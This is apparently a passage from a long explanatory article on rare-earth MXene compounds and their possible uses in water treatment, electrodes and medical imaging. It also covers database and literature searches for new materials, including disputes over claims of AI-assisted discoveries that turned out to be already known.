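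Chemists have several ways to hold the sheets in place. One group propped them apart with a seaweed-derived gel, which fixed the channels at about 7.4 ångströms. In *Engineering MXene nanochannels for water transport and desalination*, Rad (2026) put potassium, sodium, lithium, calcium or magnesium ions between the sheets and found that the choice of ion controlled both the sheet spacing and the water flow.

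Keeping water away from the MXene also works, at least for desalination by evaporation. *Exploring the potential of MXenes in advanced energy, environmental, and biomedical applications* describes a fabric with a water-repellent MXene coating that uses sunlight to evaporate salt water. The fabric evaporated 1.26 kilograms of water per square metre per hour, and about 1.22 after 40 days in salt water.

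The new rare-earth compounds are a long way from use in water filters or medicine. Bromine atoms fill much of the 3.22-ångström gap between the sheets of Ho₂CBr₂, and a water molecule is about 2.8 ångströms across, so it could hardly enter unless the sheets moved apart. A filter would need separated flakes, which nobody has yet made from these compounds. The usual recipe also starts by dispersing the flakes in water. If a bromide passes the one-day water test, the next step is to separate it into flakes in a dry solvent, collect them as a film, and use X-rays to see whether the spacing holds when the film gets wet. There is no obvious reason to expect it to outperform titanium carbide.

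### Capturing metals and removing salt with electricity

A MXene can also clean water as a loose powder that binds dissolved metals. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2014 researchers treated titanium carbide with alkali, replacing the fluorine on its surface with oxygen-containing groups that bind lead strongly. Calcium and magnesium compete poorly for the same sites because water molecules are tightly bound around them. Each gram of powder took up 140 milligrams of lead within two minutes. A kilogram could treat 4,500 kilograms of water, leaving less than 2 micrograms of lead per litre, below the World Health Organization guideline of 10.

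Titanium carbide can also remove chromium(VI), a highly toxic form of chromium, by giving it electrons that turn it into a less harmful form (*Engineering MXene Nanomaterials* covers both metals). Because the carbide supplies those electrons, the process probably uses it up.

The new carbides have halogens on their surfaces where the lead-binding powder has oxygen. Oxysulfides are more promising because they contain both oxygen and sulfur, and sulfur binds lead well. Yttrium oxysulfide would be a sensible first choice, since it avoids gadolinium. A chemist could shake the powder with hard water containing a little lead, then measure how much lead leaves the water and how much yttrium enters it. If lead takes yttrium's place in the powder, the treatment would replace one contaminant with another. The powder might also have limited capacity, because only atoms on the outside of each grain can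 take up lead.

Capacitive deionisation uses electricity to remove salt from water. The water flows between two electrodes at a low voltage, ions move into the electrodes, and reversing the voltage flushes them out. An electrode of titanium carbide with added nitrogen removed 99.5% of the lead at 1.5 volts but only 15.2% of the sodium, and it still removed 97% of the lead after five cycles. Without the nitrogen, the figure was 84.4%.

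An electrode like this has to conduct electricity, which counts against the semiconducting carbides. Zr₂PTe₂ and Hf₂PTe₂ conduct well enough, but their flakes change in air and tellurium is toxic. Researchers should hold a piece at 1.5 volts in salt water and check for dissolved tellurium before they measure how much salt these materials remove.

### Electrodes and sensors

The strongest recent evidence for MXenes in medicine comes from human tests of electrodes worn outside the body. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The usual metal electrodes need a conductive gel, and fitting a full set takes 20 to 30 minutes. In *Advancing Dry Electroencephalography With Scalable, Soft, and Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation‐Compatible Ti3C2Tx MXene*, Shankar, Michiels and colleagues (2026) made gel-free electrodes by dipping small discs of absorbent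 sponge in Ti₃C₂ ink.

In one test, five patients who had come to a hospital clinic for a routine EEG wore a headband of eight electrodes. It took about five minutes to set up. Its signals matched those from the ordinary electrodes fairly closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.93 depending on the position. A neurologist found all the key features of the standard recordings in the headband's recordings and judged the headband's quality acceptable for clinical use. In a separate test, the headband recorded for four hours without a meaningful loss of signal.

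The study included only five patients, the two recordings from each came from different sessions, and the headband still used gelled electrodes for reference. But the result is solid evidence that titanium carbide can do this job on skin for a few hours, which is an easy version of the water test. Wear may be a bigger problem. After five rounds of hard squeezing, the electrodes' impedance (their resistance to a changing current) rose from 0.3 to 5.3 kilohms. That is below the clinical limit of 10, but Shankar and colleagues suspect that flakes had come loose inside the sponge.

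Implants are at an earlier stage. *Facile Deep Brain Electrode Coating with MXene for Improved Electrode Performance* reports coating carbon fibres with titanium carbide (Ti₃C₂) and implanting them in rats' brains. The coating cut the fibres' resistance from 3,000–6,000 ohms to 78–147 ohms. *Size Scaling of the Electrochemical Performance of Ti3C2Tx MXene Microelectrode Arrays*, from 2026, cites many earlier studies in which living tissue tolerated the material well. Those findings apply to titanium carbide and may not carry over to a rare-earth compound.

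The rare-earth carbides also conduct too poorly for electrodes. If the best-conducting lanthanide MXene from Ningbo replaced Ti₃C₂ in the EEG sponge, a dry electrode's resistance would, by simple proportion, be around a million ohms, a hundred times the clinical limit.

A semiconductor is better suited to a sensor built as a transistor, where molecules that land on the surface change the current. *MXenes as emerging materials to repair electroactive tissues and organs* describes a Ti₃C₂ transistor that detected the brain chemical dopamine at 100 billionths of a mole per litre and also picked up signals from nerve cells. A rare-earth version might respond more strongly, because its current would be easier to switch off. But the sensor has to touch body fluid, which the rare-earth material must be kept away from. A good first test would be to seal a flake under a very thin layer of oxide and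 leave it in salt water for a week to see whether its current drifts.

### Heating tumours with light

In photothermal therapy, doctors would deliver particles to a tumour and shine near-infrared light on it. The particles absorb the light and heat the surrounding cells until they die. The wavelength has to be roughly 700 to 1,000 nanometres, because blood and water absorb less light in that range, so more of it gets deeper into the body. VahidMohammadi and colleagues list this as a use for MXenes, whose electrons can absorb strongly in the near infrared. Most published work on this use has been in cells and mice, so it is at a much earlier stage than the scalp electrodes.

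As in a light detector, the band gap limits which wavelengths the material can absorb. Tm₂CF₂ absorbs light below about 600 nanometres, which doesn't get far into the body. The band gaps that the Ningbo team published in *Nature* correspond to longer wavelengths, between 725 and 984 nanometres, so some of the team's chlorides and bromides could work in principle.

They would still have to last long enough in blood to reach the tumour. Slow decay might even be useful in a titanium MXene if it helped the body get rid of the particles. VahidMohammadi and colleagues describe titanium-based MXenes as nontoxic. A decaying gadolinium compound, however, could leave free gadolinium behind. Researchers could run a first test without animals by shining an 808-nanometre laser on the powder in salt water and recording the temperature and the amount of dissolved metal over several hours.

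### Gadolinium oxysulfide in medical imaging

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly those in the body's water. A radio pulse disturbs the nuclei, and the scanner measures how they recover. Gadolinium has seven unpaired electrons, which make nearby nuclei recover faster and so change the brightness of the image. Approved gadolinium agents hold each gadolinium ion inside an organic molecule called a chelate, which is meant to hold the ion until the kidneys remove it.

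Gadolinium oxysulfide particles contain far more gadolinium and are also visible by other methods. *Gadolinium oxysulfide nanoparticles as multimodal imaging agents* describes particles with a little europium added, which glow red under near-ultraviolet light and show up in MRI and X-ray scans. Cancer cells took them in easily, and they were not toxic to living cells at concentrations up to 100 micrograms per millilitre. *Multimodal gadolinium oxysulfide nanoparticles* proposes similar particles for tracking stem cells.

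The animal evidence comes from *Custom NIR Imaging of New Up‐Conversion Multimodal Gadolinium Oxysulfide Nanoparticles*. The nanoparticles combine the energy of several infrared photons and emit light at a shorter wavelength. The researchers detected them in the skin, muscle, kidney, liver and brain of rats or mice, some of them repeatedly over time, and also got promising MRI and X-ray results.

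Gd₂O₂S, a compound from the Treasure Chest, has a plausible medical use supported by experiments. The Linköping search played no part in that work, and the particles don't need to be separable into sheets to be effective. Recognising Gd₂O₂S as a MXene would help only if chemists could split it into thin sheets, which would bring more of its gadolinium close to water. The bonds between its layers make splitting it unlikely.

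Safety is the main open question. Free gadolinium that settles in the body can cause nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs, mostly in people whose kidneys work badly. Chemists have studied a close relative, gadolinium oxide, in more detail. In *Magnetic resonance imaging, gadolinium neutron capture therapy, and tumor cell detection*, uncoated oxide particles were highly toxic to both normal and tumour cells. Smaller particles with a polymer coating left 80 to 99% of cells alive at 500 micromoles of gadolinium per litre. The oxysulfide test used 100 micrograms per millilitre, which contains about 530 micromoles of gadolinium per litre. At that similar concentration, the oxysulfide did about as well as the coated oxide, though in different cells.

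Nanoparticles can pass a cell test much more easily than they can leave the body. *Current Status and Future Aspects of Gadolinium Oxide Nanoparticles* puts the size limit for removal by the kidneys at about 3 nanometres and calls for long-term toxicity tests. Chemists have made rare-earth oxysulfide particles 3 to 10 nanometres across, so most would be too big. Larger particles tend to collect in the liver and spleen. *Functionalized Lanthanide Oxide Nanoparticles for Tumor Targeting, Medical Imaging, and Therapy* reports that it is unknown how much of the metal from the oxides stays in the body long-term, or in what form. Probably no more is known about the oxysulfides.

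Another gadolinium particle, AGuIX, avoids part of this problem by carrying its gadolinium in chelates. When it broke down in human serum and urine, the main product was still chelated gadolinium (*Tuning ultrasmall theranostic nanoparticles for MRI contrast and radiation dose amplification*). An oxysulfide has no chelates to hold its gadolinium if it dissolves. The gadolinium carbide halides also lack them and probably react with water much sooner, so injecting Gd₂CF₂ or Gd₂CBr₂ would be reckless on present evidence.

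The first experiment for the oxysulfide is to keep coated particles at 37 °C for several weeks in a solution with a pH of about 4.5, as acidic as the compartments where cells would store them, and measure how much gadolinium dissolves. If very little does, the next step is to inject the particles into mice and track the gadolinium in their liver, bones and urine for at least six months.

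## What have other searches of existing records found?

Other researchers had searched much the same crystal records years before the Linköping team, looking for materials that peel into thin sheets. Their lists probably contain some of the Treasure Chest compounds. People have also searched old records for crystals whose electrons behave unusually, for links between medical papers that had no readers in common, and for enzymes in DNA databases. Some of these searches led to successful experiments. In others, a result announced as new turned out to be already known, or critics argued that it was.

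### Crystals that peel into sheets

Most of the crystal searches start from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which also supplies data to the two databases the Linköping team used. The first systematic scan of the ICSD for layered crystals, in 2013, identified 92 two-dimensional compounds. *Topology-Scaling Identification of Layered Solids and Stable Exfoliated 2D Materials* (2016) applied a similar idea to the Materials Project itself.

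The best-known search came from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. Mounet, Gibertini and colleagues (2016), in *Novel two-dimensional materials from high-throughput computational exfoliation of experimentally known compounds*, used two tests, neither of which involved machine learning. They started with geometry. Every element has a van der Waals radius, which indicates roughly how close its atoms come to others without bonding. The program treats two atoms as bonded if the distance d between them satisfies

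d < r₁ + r₂ − Δ

where r₁ and r₂ are the two radii and Δ is a margin of 1.1 to 1.5 ångströms. It then follows the bonds from atom to atom. If they link the atoms in two directions but not in the third, the crystal is layered.

The group next calculated how much energy it would take to pull the layers apart. It called a material "easily exfoliable" if this energy was below about 30 millielectronvolts per square ångström (meV/Å²) and "potentially exfoliable" if it was below 130. Graphite needs about 20. In *Novel materials in the Materials Cloud 2D database* (Campi, Mounet and colleagues, 2022), the group enlarged its list by adding a third collection of structures and slightly relaxing the geometric rule.

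A Danish database of two-dimensional materials drew on the same sources. Its builders removed corrupted, duplicate and purely theoretical entries from 585,485 records before searching the rest for layers, according to *Recent Progress of the Computational 2D Materials Database (C2DB)* (2021).

| Search | Starting records | Layered crystals | Judged peelable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topology-Scaling Identification of Layered Solids and Stable Exfoliated 2D Materials* | Database of over 65,000 compounds | 826 | – |
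| Mounet and colleagues, as published in 2018 | 108,423 unique crystals | 5,619 | 1,825 |
| *Recent Progress of the Computational 2D Materials Database (C2DB)* | 167,767 unique crystals | 2,991 | – |
| Campi and colleagues, including the 2018 list | Three collections | 9,306 | 3,077 |

The Lausanne list includes every material that experimenters commonly peel, which is a good sign for the method. But most of its entries are still predictions. Chemists have made only about 370 two-dimensional materials as single or very thin sheets, and not all by peeling.

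### Were the Treasure Chest compounds already listed?

The Lausanne list probably includes the compounds with open gaps between their sheets, but not the rest. Two yttrium compounds that Druffel and colleagues compared in 2019 illustrate the difference. The Lausanne rule treats two atoms as bonded if they are closer than the sum of their van der Waals radii minus a margin of 1.1 to 1.5 ångströms. Published radii are 2.75 ångströms for yttrium, 1.82 for chlorine and 1.46 for fluorine, so the limit is 3.07 to 3.47 ångströms for yttrium and chlorine, and 2.71 to 3.11 for yttrium and fluorine. In Y₂CCl₂, the chlorine atoms are 4.770 ångströms from the nearest yttrium in the next sheet, so the program would class the crystal as layered. In Y₂CF₂, the corresponding distance is 2.447 ångströms, so the program would find a bond across the gap and discard the crystal as three-dimensional.

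Y₂CCl₂ would also pass the energy test easily. The value that Druffel and colleagues calculated for separating its sheets comes to about 9 meV/Å².

By the same reasoning, the rule should accept the 14 compounds in the preprint's Treasure Chest that appear to have open gaps and reject the 24 that don't. Their unit cells are small enough for the Lausanne group's size limits, so most of the 14 should be on its list if the original records gave every atom's position. The database is free online, so anyone can check. A compound could have been there since 2018 and still be "unrecognised" in Linköping's sense, because the list sorts crystals by how easily they peel and doesn't label the MXenes among them.

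The 2022 extension also included the kind of halide used to make lanthanide MXenes. Its eighth most common structure type, with 31 examples, is a layered rare-earth halide, which Campi and colleagues illustrate with erbium bromide. The Ningbo team made its erbium MXenes by drawing carbon into halides of this kind.

Even earlier, in 2018, the theorists Zhou, Zhang and colleagues called Sc₂CCl₂ an MXene in *Interlayer-Decoupled Sc-Based Mxene with High Carrier Mobility and Strong Light-Harvesting Ability*, and noted that chemists had already made the bulk crystal. They calculated that electrons in a single sheet could have a mobility of about 19,000 square centimetres per volt-second in the best direction, compared with the 60 to 200 they give for molybdenum disulfide. The mobility of holes would be much lower, at about 1,100. These predictions are for a perfect sheet, and a real one would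 have lower mobility, but they give chemists a reason to remake the compound. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues nevertheless list Sc₂CCl₂ as unrecognised.

By 2025 other theorists were treating Y₂CCl₂ and Y₂CBr₂ as MXenes too. At least six of the preprint's 38 compounds had therefore been called MXenes in print before the preprint appeared. This weakens the suggestion that the Linköping team got from 38 to 33 by removing five compounds already known as MXenes, unless it counted only those that someone had both made in the laboratory and called MXenes.

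Researchers had also found some of the relevant records through ordinary reading. A 2019 paper by Druffel and colleagues cited 18 earlier papers on carbide halides of yttrium, scandium, zirconium and tungsten. It cited them to show that nobody had made a transition-metal carbide *fluoride*, so the group had little reason to list possible MXenes from them.

### Crystals without gaps

A search in Dresden looked at the crystals that the Lausanne rule rejects. *High-Throughput Prediction of Exfoliable Non-van der Waals Materials from a Universal Potential* (Barnowsky, Timm and Friedrich, 2025) screened 24,566 known crystals without weakly attached layers for ones that might still split into sheets. Experimenters have already split some crystals of this kind, such as hematite, the common iron ore, which yields thin sheets called hematene. According to idw's *From crystal to new 2D materials space*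 (2026), Rico Friedrich said that researchers had often chosen crystals for these experiments by experience and intuition.

When every atom has strong bonds in all directions, a rule that only distinguishes "bonded" from "not bonded" can't find the best place to cut. The Dresden team therefore estimated the strength of each bond with a formula that depends only on the two elements and the distance r between them:

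V(r) = D(1 − e^(α(r₀ − r)))² + Ce^(−γr)/r

The first term describes covalent and metallic bonds, and the second describes the attraction or repulsion between ions. The team used existing quantum-mechanical calculations to fit the five constants (D, α, r₀, C and γ) for each of 1,540 pairs of elements. One program then removes the weakest bonds until only sheets remain, so it can find uneven cuts. Another program tests flat planes through the crystal.

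The team ranked the results by R, the energy needed to break up the sheet divided by the energy needed to separate it from the crystal. A high R means the sheet should come away before it falls apart. The programs found 44,030 possible surfaces and sheets, of which 17,897 kept the composition of the parent crystal. The team chose the 2,531 with R above 1.5 for detailed calculations.

Barnowsky and colleagues tried the method on 29 crystals that experimenters had already split, and it predicted the right sheet for 23. That is a respectable result, but the known cases mostly have R close to 1. Hematene has an R of 1.06, so the cutoff of 1.5 would have excluded it. The team expects its predictions to be more accurate at high R, because small errors in bond strength matter less there. This is plausible, but the test provides little evidence for it.

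This search has not yet led anyone to make any of the 2,531 sheets. In further calculations, 64% were stable against small vibrations, and 49% of the single sheets were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the usual stability limit. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Search of 24,000 Crystals Reveals Thousands of New Possibilities* (2026), experiments must establish whether chemists can make the sheets.

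The Dresden method could help with the 24 Treasure Chest compounds that have no open gap. The team's program is free online, so it would be quick to check whether it cuts the 16 oxysulfides between the oxygen planes or at the sulfur.

The fluorides look more promising by the Dresden standard than by the Lausanne one. Barnowsky and colleagues use hematene's separation energy, 140 meV/Å², as a benchmark for what experimenters can separate. Druffel and colleagues calculated about 56 meV/Å² for Y₂CF₂. The comparison is rough because the methods differed, but it is reasonable to try splitting a crystal that needs less than half as much energy as hematene.

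### Topological materials

Physicists have searched the ICSD for topological materials, which are identified by a property of their electrons rather than by their shape. The surface of a topological insulator must conduct electricity, even though the interior doesn't, because of how the quantum states inside the crystal are arranged. In topological semimetals, bands of electron energies touch at points or along lines. Finding such materials used to require specialised calculations for one crystal at a time.

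Theorists then developed a shortcut based on symmetry. A program calculates how rotating or reflecting the crystal changes the electron waves at only a few special momenta. It compares the result with every pattern that could arise if the electrons stayed attached to separate atoms or bonds. If none fits, the material is topological.

Three groups published catalogues made this way in *Nature* in February 2019. Vergniory, Elcoro and colleagues, in *A complete catalogue of high-quality topological materials*, analysed 26,938 compounds and found 3,307 topological insulators and 4,078 topological semimetals. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Catalogue of topological electronic materials*, found 8,056 topological materials among 39,519. *Topological Materials Discovery from Crystal Symmetry* (2021) calls these efforts the first successful large-scale searches of their kind.

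A more complete follow-up, *All Topological Bands of All Nonmagnetic Stoichiometric Materials* (2021), covers 38,298 unique materials. Slightly more than half were topological at the energy that matters for conduction, and almost 88% had at least one topological band at some energy. The topological label is so common that a physicist looking for a useful crystal needs other criteria, such as a large band gap or a surface that is easy to measure. The broad definition of an MXene has a similar drawback.

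Researchers usually confirm a prediction by measuring the electrons that light knocks out of a crystal. This requires good samples and must be done one material at a time, so experiments cover only a small part of the catalogues.

Physicists had a name for the Treasure Chest's family of phosphide tellurides before the catalogues appeared. *Distinct multiple fermionic states in a single topological metal* describes Hf₂PTe₂ as a member of the "221 family", which refers to two metal atoms, two tellurium atoms and one phosphorus atom. The formula M₂XT₂ lists the same proportions in a different order.

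### Linking papers that had no readers in common

Existing papers can together suggest an answer that none of them states. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed this in *Fish oil, Raynaud's syndrome, and undiscovered public knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes contract too strongly in the cold. Swanson found one group of papers reporting that patients tended to have thicker blood and stickier platelets, and another reporting that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups rarely cited each other, and no paper proposed fish oil as a treatment.

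Swanson reasoned that if one set of papers connects A with B, and another connects B with C, then A may affect C. He did most of this work by searching a medical database and reading, and later worked with Neil Smalheiser on software that listed candidates for B.

A small clinical trial in 1989 supported the idea. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed their hands to cold water. Among patients who had Raynaud's without another disease causing it, the cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. The trial is weak evidence for fish oil as a treatment, but it tested the specific link Swanson had proposed.

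In 1988 Swanson used the same approach to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine through 11 intermediate topics. Later trials of magnesium gave mixed results, and an effect predicted by linking published findings can be too small to help patients even if every finding is correct.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues automated a similar idea in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They trained a program on about 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words occur near which others. The program represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, and words used in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The group then ranked chemical formulas by their similarity to "thermoelectric", which describes a material that turns heat into electricity. A high-ranking formula that had never appeared alongside the word was a candidate thermoelectric.

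To test this, the group repeatedly trained the program on abstracts published before a given year and checked whether its candidates were studied afterwards. The top 50 candidates were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be investigated as thermoelectrics within five years. Copper gallium telluride, now considered a good thermoelectric, would have been among the top five candidates four years before anyone reported its performance.

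Chemists may study a material that turns out not to work well, so this test partly measures how well the program predicts their interests. The group also calculated the electrical performance of its leading candidates and found it promising, but the paper reports no new samples. The method would probably have worked poorly on the Treasure Chest, because it needs a formula to appear in several abstracts and Corbett's group often used a different notation.

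### What language models do with the literature

Large language models can work with whole papers and with several vocabularies at once, which removes some of these limits. In February 2025 Google announced a system of cooperating models that propose and criticise hypotheses, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on the question of how a certain kind of parasitic DNA spreads between species of bacteria. His group had spent years working out the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days, the system ranked the group's explanation first: the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, and the tails determine which bacteria it can enter.

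*New Scientist* then pointed out that the group had published a paper in 2023 about this DNA taking tails from viruses, and that the system had been given that paper. Penadés replied that all the pieces had already been published and the system had put them together. That fairly describes Swanson's method. Such work is still useful, but it is a smaller step than the first headlines suggested, and the evidence that the explanation was right came from the independent experiments by Penadés's group.

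In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Google's model 700 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. They report results on 13. For eight, the answer was already in the literature, and for the other five, the model produced proofs that seemed new. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anybody noticing the source.

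The high share of rediscoveries in that early sample shows why somebody has to check each answer against older work. It is not a limit on what models can do, because they have since proved major theorems that nobody had proved before.

### An enzyme system in DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The agents were copies of the model working on parts of the same task. The system resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The databases contain far more sequences than biologists have studied, so a system can be on record for years before anyone notices it. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

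Researchers connected with the University of Copenhagen objected. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

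Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to *The New York Times* in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If both statements are correct, the Copenhagen conversations could not have reached the agents by either route. Two groups searching the same public sequences could also easily find the same thing independently. Mestre's question about guidance would remain, but a full record of the instructions given to the agents could largely settle it.

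A search of the published literature would not have revealed the overlap, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. The dispute is therefore about credit and how much the agents did alone. It does not cast doubt on the existence of the sequences. Finding out what the enzymes do requires separate laboratory work.

### Known results presented as new

Three other disputes concern results that were already public. The largest began in November 2023, when Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The paper described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software chose recipes, partly by learning from published ones, and robots mixed and heated powders. The paper reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

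Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. They found the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns often unreliable. They also judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that chemists already knew these versions.

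Disorder here means that two elements share positions at random. Computer predictions usually give each element its own positions, because this is much easier to calculate. If two metals have similar atoms, heating them together may produce a random mixture instead. That mixture may have been in the literature for decades, but its X-ray pattern can look very similar to that of the ordered compound.

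Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This defence is partly reasonable, because the robots did make most of their products without human help, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the paper's title.

A similar problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to generate candidates for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They had one candidate, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, synthesized and measured its bulk modulus as 169 gigapascals. Juelsholt (2025) replied in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*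 that the sample was a disordered compound that had been reported in 1972 and was in the model's training data.

Microsoft had already disclosed that tantalum and chromium were mixed in the sample. The measurement still shows that a compound close to the one the model suggested has roughly the requested stiffness. But if Juelsholt is right, the experiment can't show that the model can invent a material, which was the more interesting claim.

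In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on the site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

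Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicised the results, replied that the model had found only solutions that were already in the literature, and that this was valuable because such papers are hard to find. He had a point, since some of the answers were in obscure places or used different terminology, and Bloom could now update the entries. The result would have been a success from the start if it had been described as a literature search.

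### What separates the successes from the errors

A precise search target helps because other people can apply it. The Lausanne group gave a distance rule and an energy limit, so a reader can work out in minutes what the group's program would do with Y₂CCl₂. Swanson named a substance, a disease and the changes in blood that connected them, which was specific enough for a trial. The term "novel material" is much vaguer. It can mean that a compound is absent from one database, that nobody has published it, or that its atoms are in an order nobody has seen. The A-Lab and MatterGen disputes were largely about which meaning applied.

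Gaps in records matter most when someone takes them as evidence that nothing exists. Bloom's site listed a problem as open when Bloom knew of no solution, but in the October 2025 announcement that listing was presented as proof that no solution existed. The missing experimental tags in Linköping's databases were equally unreliable as evidence, and the Linköping team treated them as a reason to search the literature.

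Crystal records have a less obvious gap, because searches can filter out many entries. The ICSD had 193,426 entries when *All Topological Bands of All Nonmagnetic Stoichiometric Materials* appeared, but only 96,196 had whole-number formulas and usable structure files. Mounet and colleagues also removed entries in which an atomic position is only partly occupied, which was sensible for their purpose because the properties of such crystals are hard to calculate. But disordered compounds are recorded this way, so a novelty check against a filtered database can miss the kind of known compound that caused trouble for the A-Lab and MatterGen.

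This error is less likely with Linköping's 11 new compounds, because a rare-earth metal, carbon and a halogen differ too much in size and charge to swap places readily. The main risk is that somebody else made the compounds first, as the Ningbo team may have done with two.

Checking for earlier work is usually the step that takes the least effort, and the software that finds a candidate can often do part of it. The check has to cover other names and other fields. A search for "Sc₂CCl₂" and "MXene" should have found the 2018 paper by Zhou and colleagues, but only someone who knew the physics would have thought to search for "221 family". Asking a specialist is often the best way to find such names. Solid-state chemists recognised the A-Lab's products, and Bloom recognised the mistake about the Erdős problems almost at once.

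An experiment can show that a compound exists, that a sheet can be separated from a crystal or that a treatment works, but it can't show that the result is new. The A-Lab and MatterGen both had real samples, and critics still disputed their novelty. The thousands of crystals on the Lausanne and Dresden lists are real, because experimenters reported them, but most haven't been proven to split into sheets.
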